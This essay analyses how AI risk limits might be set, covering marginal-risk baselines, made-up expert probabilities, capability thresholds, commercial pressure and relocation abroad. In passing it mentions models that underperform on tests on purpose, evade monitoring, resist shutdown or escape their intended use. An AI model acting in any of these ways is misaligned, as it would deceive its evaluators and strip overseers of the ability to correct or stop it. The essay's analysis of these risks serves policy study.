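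An assessment of marginal risk depends on its baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which they use. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that some companies' policies, like OpenAI's, allow weaker safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's framework because comparing a model with those already available makes its assessments depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

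With a moving baseline, many small increases can add up to a large one. If each new model raises the risk of a biological attack by 10% compared with the models already on sale, the risk is nearly eleven times as high after 25 models. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Raman and colleagues consider it especially dangerous for downloadable models, because a developer cannot take them back.

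European transport regulators use a comparison that looks similar, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. In railway signalling, the total risk then stays level or falls, because a new system usually replaces the old one. A new AI model is usually added to the others already in use, so it can increase the total risk even if it meets the same standard.

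For loss of control, the argument is even weaker. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that these scenarios, unlike cybercrime, have no baseline from before AI. The company might show that its model is no more capable than its rivals' models, but not that the model's aims are as safe.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares AI companies to badly secured laboratories that might each start a pandemic. A reply gives the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 99.2%, and it falls only to 96% if one developer stops. If each developer's risk were low, one developer stopping would reduce the total by nearly the full amount of its own risk. Each developer can therefore best use marginal risk as an excuse when the industry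 as a whole is most dangerous.

### Invented numbers and measurable substitutes

One objection to all these calculations is that the experts invented their numbers. Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to make informed judgements without data to calibrate against. A hard limit also gives a company a reason to want low estimates. The second expert could bring the middle estimate below 1 in 10,000 just by lowering the probability of each step from 25% to just under 16%, and nobody could show that the change was dishonest.

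Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors, including outsiders, estimate each step. An assessor who sees only one step cannot easily manipulate the total estimate, so this reduces deliberate bias, but not errors that all the assessors share.

The best-effort duty is less sensitive to the numbers in this case. A £1 billion measure that cuts the risk by 1% is compulsory on all three estimates, even with a disproportion factor of 1. Whether the developer meets the hard limit, however, depends on which expert is right. A company that sells the model accepts some level of risk even if it refuses to put a number on it.

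Capability thresholds avoid some of the guesswork, because a company can test whether a model is able to break into a secure computer network more reliably than it can estimate how often the model would choose to. A low enough threshold also works without verified alignment, since a model that cannot evade monitoring or resist shutdown is not very dangerous whatever its aims, but the imaginary company's model is already too capable for that defence.

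A model may also perform badly in a test on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence than it seems. Risk also depends on more than capability, since the same ability may be much more dangerous where criminals have easy access to the model or where society's defences are weak. Koessler and colleagues also warn that companies may set needlessly strict thresholds if they consider whether a harm is possible but ignore how likely it is. Raman and colleagues accept some excess caution. For models that anyone will be able to download, they suggest a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert.

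### Limits that loosen under pressure

If the company earns £50 billion a year, it loses about £1 billion for every week off the market. It will want a looser limit, and a government that needs the tax revenue may want one too. In Groningen, the numerical risk limit stayed the same, but the deadline for strengthening houses kept moving.

A best-effort duty can also loosen, and less visibly than a hard limit. Where the law relies on the "state of the art", the standard falls if the leading companies become less careful. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of Google, which said in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept to keep up with OpenAI. No legislature had to vote on that change, while changing a number in a statute at least requires a public decision.

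Governments can make a limit harder to abandon by deciding the consequences in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting expected harm into categories and specifying beforehand which safeguards and responses apply to each. A limit should still change when researchers learn something new about the danger, but a rival's release of a similar model usually doesn't provide such evidence, at least for loss of control.

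### Moving to a laxer country

The company could also move abroad. When a dangerous factory leaves, it takes most of its risk with it, but an AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere. The strict country would lose the jobs and the power to inspect the company while its residents remained in danger.

This could make a hard limit worse than a best-effort duty. Suppose the duty would lead the company to halve its risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A hard limit of 1 in 10,000 would make it either stop or move to a country with no rules and keep its risk at 1 in 1,000. If the chance of its moving is above 50%, the expected risk is higher under the limit than under the duty.

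The company is probably less likely to move if the strict country is a large market. That country's government can ban sales of the model there wherever the company is based, so moving would not recover those customers. The company would also need staff and enormous computing power in its new home. But a sales ban does little if the company can earn enough elsewhere, or if the danger comes from a model it uses only internally. An agreement among the few countries with enough computing power would work better than one country's limit. A best-effort duty creates some of the same pressure to leave, since it could require the company to spend billions of pounds a year.

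### The benefits lost by stopping

The most serious drawback of a hard limit is that it might block a safe model. If the optimist is right, keeping the model off the market loses a million lives a year and prevents only 80,000 expected deaths, a net loss of 920,000 lives. If the pessimist is right, selling it causes a net loss of 79 million. Ziosi and colleagues describe robust decision making, a method from climate planning that checks how each option performs across many possible futures. On that approach, waiting looks better here because its worst result is far less bad. Assuming one of the two experts is right, selling would be better on average only if the optimist were at least about 86 times as likely to be right as the pessimist.

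Supporters of the model could reply that society never insists on this much caution. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that nobody makes drivers travel at 5 kilometres an hour, although it would save lives. The comparison shows that benefits should count, but road accidents happen one at a time, and governments can change the speed limit after seeing the results, which they could not do with a limit on AI after the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

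Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators consider benefits when they set the limit, not when they apply it to a particular company. This would account for benefits without weakening the limit in each case. If AI is more useful than other industries, its limit could be looser from the start. In the example, saving a million lives a year would justify a limit of about 1 in 8,000, close to the existing British figure.

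A company that stops one model can also still provide some of the benefits of AI. Raman and colleagues suggest that regulators ban only certain uses, such as healthcare or lending, when the risks there are too uncertain. That would do little about a model that could escape from any use, but the company could keep selling an older model that is too weak to cause the catastrophe. If the older model saved 800,000 of the million lives, holding back the new one would mean 200,000 more deaths a year, and the new model would be worth releasing only if its yearly risk was below about 1 in 40,000.
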